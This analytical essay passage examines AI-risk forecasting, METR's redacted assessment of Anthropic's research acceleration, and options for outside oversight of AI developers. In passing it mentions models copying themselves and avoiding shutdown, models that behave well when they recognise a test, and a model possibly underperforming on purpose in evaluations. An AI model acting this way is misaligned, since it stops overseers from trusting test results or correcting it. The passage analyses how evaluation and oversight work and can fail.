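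Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster's was 1 per cent. The two groups differed most about AI.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. Another thought written comments were unsuited to such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

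In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute reports that by the end both sides could summarise each other's arguments well.

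The two groups still disagreed after the debate. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but not all of that drop was due to the debate. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

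The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5 per cent. Both sides also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that even careful forecasters don't form these beliefs independently.

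The two groups disagreed partly because they had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Adding participants would not settle which starting point suits AI, but discussion may still be useful if it shows decision-makers what they are choosing between.

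### Why forecasting capabilities is not forecasting harm

In the same project, the sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent, but their estimates of the chance that AI would destroy civilisation differed by a factor of more than 100. Even perfect forecasts of test scores would therefore have left most of their disagreement unresolved.

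The 2022 results support the same conclusion, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The tournament therefore gives no good reason to trust either those who fear extinction or those who don't. The experts' advantage on the four AI questions doesn't provide one either, because knowing that a model will win a mathematics medal doesn't show what it will do with its abilities or how governments will respond.

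AI's capabilities can also grow faster than its effects over a short period. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right even though they had badly underestimated what AI could do. Harm might also lag behind capabilities. A model that finds security flaws much sooner than expected won't necessarily lead to more disruption at hospitals if defenders use it to repair the flaws first.

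Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. People who answer so differently can't have had a firm estimate, and averaging more of their answers would mostly show the effect of the question's wording. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the survey tested only the public.

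Neither the experts in the 2022 tournament nor those in the 2023 project were a random sample of their field, so their medians don't show what AI experts in general believe. About 42 per cent of the 2022 experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers of the 2023 project found the worried experts through that movement and through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the work.

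### Did amateurs beat analysts with secret information?

Another forecasting result seems to bear directly on the objection that outsiders lack restricted evidence. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that top amateur forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than American intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Many people have cited this as proof that superforecasters beat analysts who have access to classified information.

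Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, re-examined the evidence and found that it didn't support this claim. The main study, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions about world events in 2013 and 2014. It compared the Good Judgment Project, a research team that had recruited thousands of volunteers, with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on the outcomes and the prices served as forecasts.

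The project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market. But the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the forecasts:

- The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.
- A prediction market of volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market.
- The winning method gave more weight to volunteers with better records and relevant expertise, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

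Moving the average forecast towards an extreme makes sense when people hold different evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50 per cent, and each then learns a separate fact that raises their estimate to 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and reach about 93 per cent. If all three had learned the same fact, 70 per cent would be right and the adjustment would make the forecast worse.

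Leech and Yagudin first described the winners as superforecasters but corrected this after readers objected. The winning forecasts came from a mix of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. Two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that there was no direct comparison between superforecasters and analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the company has no data on whether any single superforecaster was more accurate than any single analyst in the study. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he may have seen different results.

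The analysts may not have been forecasting within their expertise. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble. It is also unclear how much the analysts' secret information helped, since people could study many of the questions from public sources.

The corrected result supports wide participation better, in some ways, than the popular version does. Thousands of volunteers without access to classified information outperformed a prediction market of professionals who had it, and the volunteers didn't all need to be exceptional. But they succeeded because the project tracked their accuracy and gave more weight to those who did well, and they would have lost if their forecasts had been weighted equally.

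Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Leech and Yagudin suggested, with only 40 per cent confidence, that machine learning might be different because knowledge of the field could matter more there. Results on the AI questions from the 2022 tournament have since matched their suggestion.

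### What AI forecasters change

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026, the difference between several AI systems and superforecasters was too small to distinguish from chance, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

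Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast* (2026), objecting that the human forecasts dated from 2024, when superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom revised their answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a newer contest, which avoids the problem of old data, between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. They had led by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

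Good Judgment's other objection is that AI systems may copy prediction markets. Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none had clearly beaten the market price, and neither had the superforecasters' median. An AI system that repeats the market's forecast can be accurate, but a group that already knows the price gains nothing by consulting the system.

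In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the ten best trailed by only 0.26. Adding the weaker systems made the team's forecasts much worse, as adding weakly informed voters to a small expert panel can.

For outsiders, the main benefit of AI forecasting is its lower cost. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A citizens' assembly or the government of a small country can now get comparable forecasts from AI on many subjects almost immediately. This weakens the case for recruiting members of the public as forecasters, since they would have to improve on a cheap AI forecast as well as an expert's guess. Members of the public could still propose questions, which matters because forecasters don't estimate the chance of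 a hazard that nobody has thought to ask about.

The AI systems are least reliable when forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did. Adding AI forecasters to a human panel would not have corrected this error, because both groups made it.

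AI systems also have trouble with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. In tests about a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Researchers there told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

Choosing safeguards depends on questions of this kind, and even an accurate answer can mislead. Suppose an assembly asks how likely a hospital attack is if the developer sells its model only to vetted customers. Developers may restrict sales mainly when a model is unusually dangerous, so attacks could be more common after restricted releases than after open ones, even if vetting prevents many of them. The assembly needs to know how vetting would change the likelihood of an attack for the same model.

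Nobody can release the same model twice under identical conditions and compare the results, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. Success would show that a system can tell causes from coincidences in a game whose rules are fixed and known, unlike those governing a new AI model's behaviour.

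## What specialised and secret knowledge does to the argument

The volunteers outperformed intelligence analysts who had classified information, but the questions were about world events, many of which anyone could study from public sources. Outsiders have much less information when they judge a frontier AI model. This raises two separate objections to wider participation: specialised knowledge takes training to understand, and even well-trained outsiders cannot see restricted evidence.

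In the release example, suppose the developer's records describe 400 attempts by the model to break into a practice network, 12 of them successful. A hospital technician who obtained the records could read those numbers, but she would need training to judge whether the practice network was harder to attack than a real hospital's, or whether the model had detected the test and performed below its ability. A security researcher in Nairobi already has the training to judge both, but needs access to the records.

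Experts can summarise what they know, but readers without the same skill have to trust the summary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Few lay readers would have noticed these faults.

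### What developers withhold and why

Developers withhold four main kinds of evidence. The first is information about unreleased models, which staff may use for months before the public hears of them. The second is the results of internal evaluations. In an updated version of its review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report relied on the staff survey, unpublished tests of AI research ability, and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Developers have a good reason to hide test questions, since a later model might learn the answers in training.

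AI companies conceal how fast their research is moving and which methods they use, because competitors could copy them. They also withhold dangerous details, such as the instructions a model gave when testers asked it to help make a pathogen. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information.

Information hazards are a reason to withhold methods, but seldom conclusions. A developer can withhold the steps for making a pathogen and still announce that its model helps amateurs make one. But outsiders who can't see the steps can't check how much the model helped.

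Wider participation makes secrets harder to keep. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that somebody leaks it is about 5 per cent with five people and 63 per cent with 100. A larger group is also more likely to notice a hazard, for the same reason. It might therefore make sense to ask an assembly of 100 people what could go wrong without giving them dangerous details, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

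A developer can have both commercial and safety reasons to keep the same detail secret. For example, a faster way to train models is valuable to competitors, and it is also dangerous if competition already leaves too little time for safety work. Outsiders who hear only that a detail is sensitive can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its profits.

Secrecy also matters more for some questions than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR marked in the text. When METR later studied the speed of research at Anthropic, the company withheld much more.

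### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, people may have less time to notice a new model's dangers before the next one arrives.

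METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published measurement combined scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

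Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to its opening notice, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

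The redactions also kept information from some of METR's own staff. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Although she is an AI specialist employed by METR, she had to take its word on that point, as any member of the public would.

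The secret evidence changed the interpretation more than it changed the published estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only released models could argue that one model had jumped ahead while the general pace stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation hard to maintain, but raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

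People with inside access still disagreed. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration AI had caused. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Insiders therefore have only a limited advantage on such a question.

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator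 implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but Anthropic had set a warning threshold at about two, and the private version would have told readers much more about how close the company was to it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by then.

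### Why a crowd cannot do better than its evidence

Suppose outsiders judge a series of AI models from the same public evidence, which points to the right conclusion in 70 per cent of cases and to the wrong one in the rest. Each outsider has an 80 per cent chance of reading the evidence correctly, independently of the others. When the evidence is misleading, only those who misread it reach the right conclusion.

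Let M be the probability that a majority reads the evidence correctly. The majority's probability of being right is then

0.7M + 0.3(1 − M).

By Condorcet's theorem, M approaches 1 as the group grows, so the majority's accuracy approaches 70 per cent. It cannot exceed 70 per cent, because it increases with M and M cannot exceed 1.

| Outsiders | Majority reads the evidence correctly | Majority is right |
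|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% |
| 5 | 94% | 67.7% |
| 11 | 99% | 69.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more general version in 2013, in which a group's shared circumstances, including its evidence, limit how accurate it can be. In a very large group, the probability that the majority is right equals the chance that these circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side.

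Because of this limit, restricted evidence poses a different problem from specialised knowledge. Training outsiders to read the public evidence better would bring a small group's accuracy closer to 70 per cent, but even a panel of perfect readers could not exceed that figure. An insider with better evidence might be right 85 per cent of the time, and no number of outsiders relying on the public evidence could match her.

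*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that if the standard of proof is high enough, a jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is. Similarly, if a law allowed the release of a model only when people could be 95 per cent sure it was safe, a unanimous vote by the million readers of the public evidence in the example would not meet the standard, because it would justify only 70 per cent confidence.

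Outsiders can raise the limit by finding new evidence, but not by rereading the evidence that others already have. If they had five independent sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, and followed the majority, they could be right about 84 per cent of the time. Such sources might include hospital incident records, users' complaints and tests by a foreign institute.

But sources that seem independent can all be wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of several doctors testing the same patient for a virus when something about the patient's body makes every test unreliable. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead several teams of testers in the same way.

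### When an insider holds back warnings

The insider's beliefs are right 85 per cent of the time, but the public may hear something different. Suppose she assesses 400 models, half of them dangerous, and is equally accurate on both kinds. She identifies 170 of the 200 dangerous models and mistakenly flags 30 safe ones. Now suppose she or her employer suppresses half of her correct warnings and half of her mistaken ones, and lets those models pass as safe.

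| Who decides (hypothetical) | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large crowd with public evidence | 140 | 60 | 60 | 70% |
| Insider who reports every warning | 170 | 30 | 30 | 85% |
| Insider with half her warnings suppressed | 85 | 115 | 15 | 67.5% |

The insider's advantage disappears, and 115 of the 130 remaining errors are missed dangers. The crowd becomes more accurate overall once more than about 43 per cent of warnings are suppressed. If missed dangers matter most, the insider loses her advantage at about 18 per cent.

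Outsiders who suspect suppression can partly correct for it. A published warning is as reliable as before, since 85 of the 100 published are correct. But the absence of a warning is much less reassuring, because a model with no published warning now has a 38 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 15 per cent without suppression. Outsiders could therefore act on every published warning and otherwise follow the public evidence. If the two sources erred independently, this would make them right about 74 per cent of the time and reduce the missed dangers from 115 to about 35.

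Nobody knows how often real developers suppress warnings, because outsiders never hear the suppressed ones. The Anthropic case was milder than suppression, because the company understated an estimate in public but showed the private version to an evaluator who was free to report the discrepancy.

### Money, careers and the effects of secrecy

Commercial interest could distort an insider's report even if nobody lies. When METR published its findings, Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest share sale ever, according to Chan and Huamani. A company in that position has a reason to reassure people about risk, but rapid progress also attracts investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. No published evidence shows that the share sale influenced the August report's wording.

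Another difficulty is that when a developer can block reviews, readers can't tell from the published ones alone how many it has blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

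Employees may also keep quiet to protect themselves. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Even without such agreements, an employee who raises a false alarm may lose colleagues' respect at once, while one who says nothing about an unlikely disaster will usually face no consequences.

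Insiders can miss problems even when they have strong reasons to find them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against chemical and biological misuse, and the company hadn't noticed it earlier. Secrecy makes such oversights more likely to last because fewer people can spot them.

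Secrecy can also make insiders worse listeners. In 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with highly classified papers, warned Henry Kissinger that access to secrets would make it hard for him to learn from anyone without that access, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. Experiments by the psychologist Mark Travers and colleagues in 2014 support part of this warning. People judged the same foreign-policy information to be of higher quality when they thought it had been secret.

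The Bay of Pigs invasion is a well-documented example of secrecy contributing to a mistake. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The planners hoped the landing would set off an uprising, and told President Kennedy that if it did not, the exiles could escape into the Escambray mountains.

Public evidence counted against both assumptions. In 1960 the American researcher Lloyd Free surveyed Cubans in towns and cities and found strong support for Castro. Any good map would have shown that the mountains were about 80 miles from the landing site, with swamps in between. The escape plan had made sense for an earlier site near the mountains, but Kennedy's advisers didn't reconsider it properly when the site changed.

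Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who attended the meetings, later complained that the people who had designed the operation were also judging its chances. Secrecy rules had excluded the State Department's intelligence staff and most of the CIA's own analysts. The rules did little to keep the plan from Castro, since American newspapers had already reported that exiles were training for an invasion. Senator William Fulbright, who had learned about the plan largely from the press, sent Kennedy a memorandum opposing it.

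The case also resembles the example of the suppressed warning. In November 1960, CIA planners wrote that a landing of this kind could not succeed without the American military. Kennedy, who ruled out open military involvement, apparently never heard of that assessment.

One failure, the Bay of Pigs, can't show how often secrecy leads to errors, and scholars disagree about the reasons for it. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed the advisers' desire for unanimity, while Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy was mainly weighing the political damage from cancelling the operation. Wider participation might have helped under either account, but the people most obviously missing were government specialists on Cuba. The case is therefore better evidence for consulting more experts than for consulting the public.

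### How laypeople can choose between experts

Even if developers published everything, most people would still have to rely on someone else's reading of it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, their interests, their past records, what others think of their competence, and how many other experts agree with each of them.

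A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman recognised that this might only show which expert is the better debater. That problem is more serious now that AI systems can out-argue champion debaters with claims that listeners can't check.

Counting supporters helps little if most of them copied the same leader. Someone who reads an open letter about AI risk can count the signatures but usually can't tell how many signatories examined the evidence.

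Qualifications don't show who is right about AI risk either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the fear. The award shows that all three understand how the technology works, but estimating the danger requires other knowledge too.

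Interests are easier for laypeople to assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its findings more credible, but it depended on the company for access and used free tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for their models). METR was also not inclined towards its conclusion, since according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes bias towards that conclusion less likely, but it also means the team's earlier expectation was wrong.

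Goldman thought that past records might be a novice's best guide to which experts to trust. People who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check a prediction by looking up on the day. Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked in a similar way, and experts have done better on them than superforecasters or the public. But the 2022 tournament suggested that a good record on test scores is weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophe.

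### How disagreement among experts weakens deference

Deference is easiest to justify when experts largely agree. If ten independent experts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, vote six to four that a model is safe, the majority has two extra votes. Each vote multiplies the odds by four, so the odds that the majority is right are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. On this calculation, even a divided panel deserves considerable trust.

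But the division is a reason to doubt that the experts are so competent. Ten experts of competence 0.8 would split evenly or six to four only 12 per cent of the time, whereas ten experts who were guessing at random between two answers would do so 66 per cent of the time.

If specialists do little better than chance on a question, laypeople with less information are unlikely to do better. Decision-makers then face a wide range of plausible risks, and how cautious to be is largely a question of values. Expert disagreement therefore strengthens the case for asking the public how much risk is acceptable, but not for asking it how likely disaster is.

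Secret evidence would not settle every disagreement. The sceptics and worried participants who debated AI risk in 2023 disagreed partly because they had different starting points. A developer's files might show what its latest model can do, but not which starting point is right. Laboratory staff therefore have a much clearer advantage in judging present capabilities than whether AI will eventually cause a catastrophe.

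### Which of the five tasks the objection affects

| Task | Effect of specialised knowledge | Effect of restricted evidence | Case for wider participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating probabilities | Laypeople struggle to interpret tests | Public evidence limits everyone outside | Defeated for a mass vote; weakened for outside experts |
| Choosing measures | Few people can judge a technical safeguard | Outsiders can't examine unreleased safeguards | Weakened |
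| Identifying hazards | Matters for technical hazards, much less for everyday ones | Hides hazards in unreleased models | Weakened for new models; intact for everyday use |
| Deciding what risk is acceptable | People need a clear explanation | People need an honest estimate | Largely intact |
| Checking conduct | Some records need expert reading | Hides the records | Intact, but needs access |

The objection is most damaging to probability estimates. In a mass vote on how likely a model is to enable a hospital attack, voters would lack the training to judge the evidence, and the evidence they saw would omit the most important tests. Outside experts have the training and lack only the missing evidence, so access to it could make their estimates useful.

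Outsiders can test the safeguards in whatever a developer has released, and they can say what delay or inconvenience they would accept for greater safety. They are badly placed to diagnose an emergency within hours, because that takes specialists who already know the system. A citizens' assembly could still decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency.

Despite this objection, wider participation can improve decisions about acceptable risk, but not if participants are given false information. If a developer tells people that the chance of a serious attack is 0.1 per cent when its own staff believe it is 3 per cent, people may accept a risk that they would otherwise have refused. An assembly can't protect itself from this by deliberating for longer.

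Secrecy is a reason for more people to check a developer's conduct, and checking may require less disclosure than developers fear. Anthropic had published its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which was progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI a plausible cause. METR, whose staff had seen the redacted evidence, released its main estimates. Cotra, who had not seen that evidence, compared these few figures with the threshold and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

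## How restricted evidence could reach a wider body

Restricted evidence can reach a wider body in several ways, including through outside evaluators such as METR. In each case, someone has to see the evidence and pass on enough of it for others to use.

| Arrangement | Who sees the restricted evidence | What reaches the wider body | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Specialists | Estimates and summaries | Whether decisions stayed within limits the public set |
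| Evaluators inside companies | A few independent specialists | Redacted reports | The published reasoning |
| International expert panels | Usually nobody on the panel | A review of published research | Almost everything the panel cites |
| Secure briefings | A few laypeople or politicians | Their verdict | Who took part and what they decided |
| AI representatives | AI agents | A policy the agents agreed on | Very little |

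### Leaving the diagnosis to specialists

Under a division of labour, the public never sees the restricted evidence. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that specialists diagnose technical incidents, partly because sharing the details with an assembly could create information hazards. The assembly would decide beforehand how much risk to accept, and review afterwards whether institutions respected its decision.

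The essay's precedent is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly selected people considered how to cut emissions fairly. But some of their 149 proposals went beyond values to technical matters, such as insulating buildings.

Company leaders currently make many of these value judgments. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and thinks most people would refuse the trade. In a poll Austin cites, 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. An assembly could show what people would accept after studying the matter, which a poll doesn't.

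The division also assumes that specialists can report facts without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such a mistake inductive risk.

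Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do L times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, releasing it has the lower expected harm when pL < 1 − p, which means

p < 1/(1 + L).

If L is 19, the developer should release the model only if the chance of danger is below 5 per cent. If L is 4, the limit is 20 per cent. Specialists who see a 10 per cent chance of danger and report only that the model is "safe enough" have therefore assumed that L is less than 9, which is a value judgment.

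Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do. In this example, the assembly would choose L and the specialists would report 10 per cent. But Rudner had already argued that settling on 10 per cent also means accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is 10 per cent.

Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in 2000 by showing that values can affect the data themselves. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

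AI testers face similar choices. Suppose that 12 of a model's 400 attempts to break into a practice network succeed, and that in eight others the network crashes just before the last step. The success rate is 3 per cent if the testers count those eight as failures and 5 per cent if they count them as successes. If the assembly has said that sales should be restricted at any rate above 4 per cent, the testers' choice determines whether the model meets that condition.

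An assembly can reduce this problem by telling specialists which kind of error it fears more and asking them to report both figures. But it can't foresee every doubtful case, and if it sees only the final figure, it can't tell which choices produced it. Its later review of the developer's conduct is likewise limited to the records it receives, so someone independent needs to see the originals.

### Evaluators inside the companies

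In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
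| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| Restrictions | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

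Giving up the veto makes METR's published reports more informative, because readers no longer have to wonder how many others Anthropic blocked. Redactions cause a similar but smaller problem. Even a narrow right to redact can leave readers unable to check a conclusion, as METR's November report showed.

Delays in publishing a report matter most before a release. A report on a dangerous model that appears two months after the model goes on sale is too late to inform the decision to release it, though it can still help people judge the company's conduct. OpenAI's terms allow it to request a delay, so the timing depends largely on how readily evaluators agree.

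Several evaluators are better than one if their errors are independent. But METR works with both companies, so a fault in its methods could affect judgments about both. If the companies allowed it, evaluators could also read one another's redacted passages and report publicly whether these supported the conclusions.

Even full access can't reveal what nobody knows. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". An evaluator can't always remove that uncertainty but can tell the public how large it is, which helps people decide what risk to accept.

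### Broader panels of experts

International panels bring in many more specialists, but they mostly work from published evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its February 2026 edition had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but neither group had the power to demand a company's files.

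The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar limitation. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

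These panels are easier to check than embedded evaluators, because any specialist can read the studies they cite and dispute the panel's interpretation. But their judgments are still limited by what public evidence can show, however many members they have.

A rule about nationality doesn't guarantee that members will make independent errors, since members from different countries may have read the same papers. The UN panel could judge risks better if members brought their own evidence, such as records of AI-assisted fraud in languages that developers seldom test.

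Governments can also give foreign specialists access to unreleased models, but this access is fragile. In *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, Linford (2026) reported in October that Washington had dropped a request for American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. A scientific panel that relied on such access could lose it for diplomatic reasons when it was most needed.

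The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty could let foreign inspectors in without exposing every secret. A member state that accuses another of cheating can ask for inspectors to visit a suspected site. The host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens or have the inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no state is known to have requested this kind of inspection, so the procedure remains untested.

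Random sampling would suit AI records well. Suppose a developer has misdescribed 40 of its 400 test logs. Inspectors who read 20 logs that they picked at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40, and the other 380 logs would remain secret. But they could sample only the logs the developer admitted to having.

### Secure briefings for laypeople and politicians

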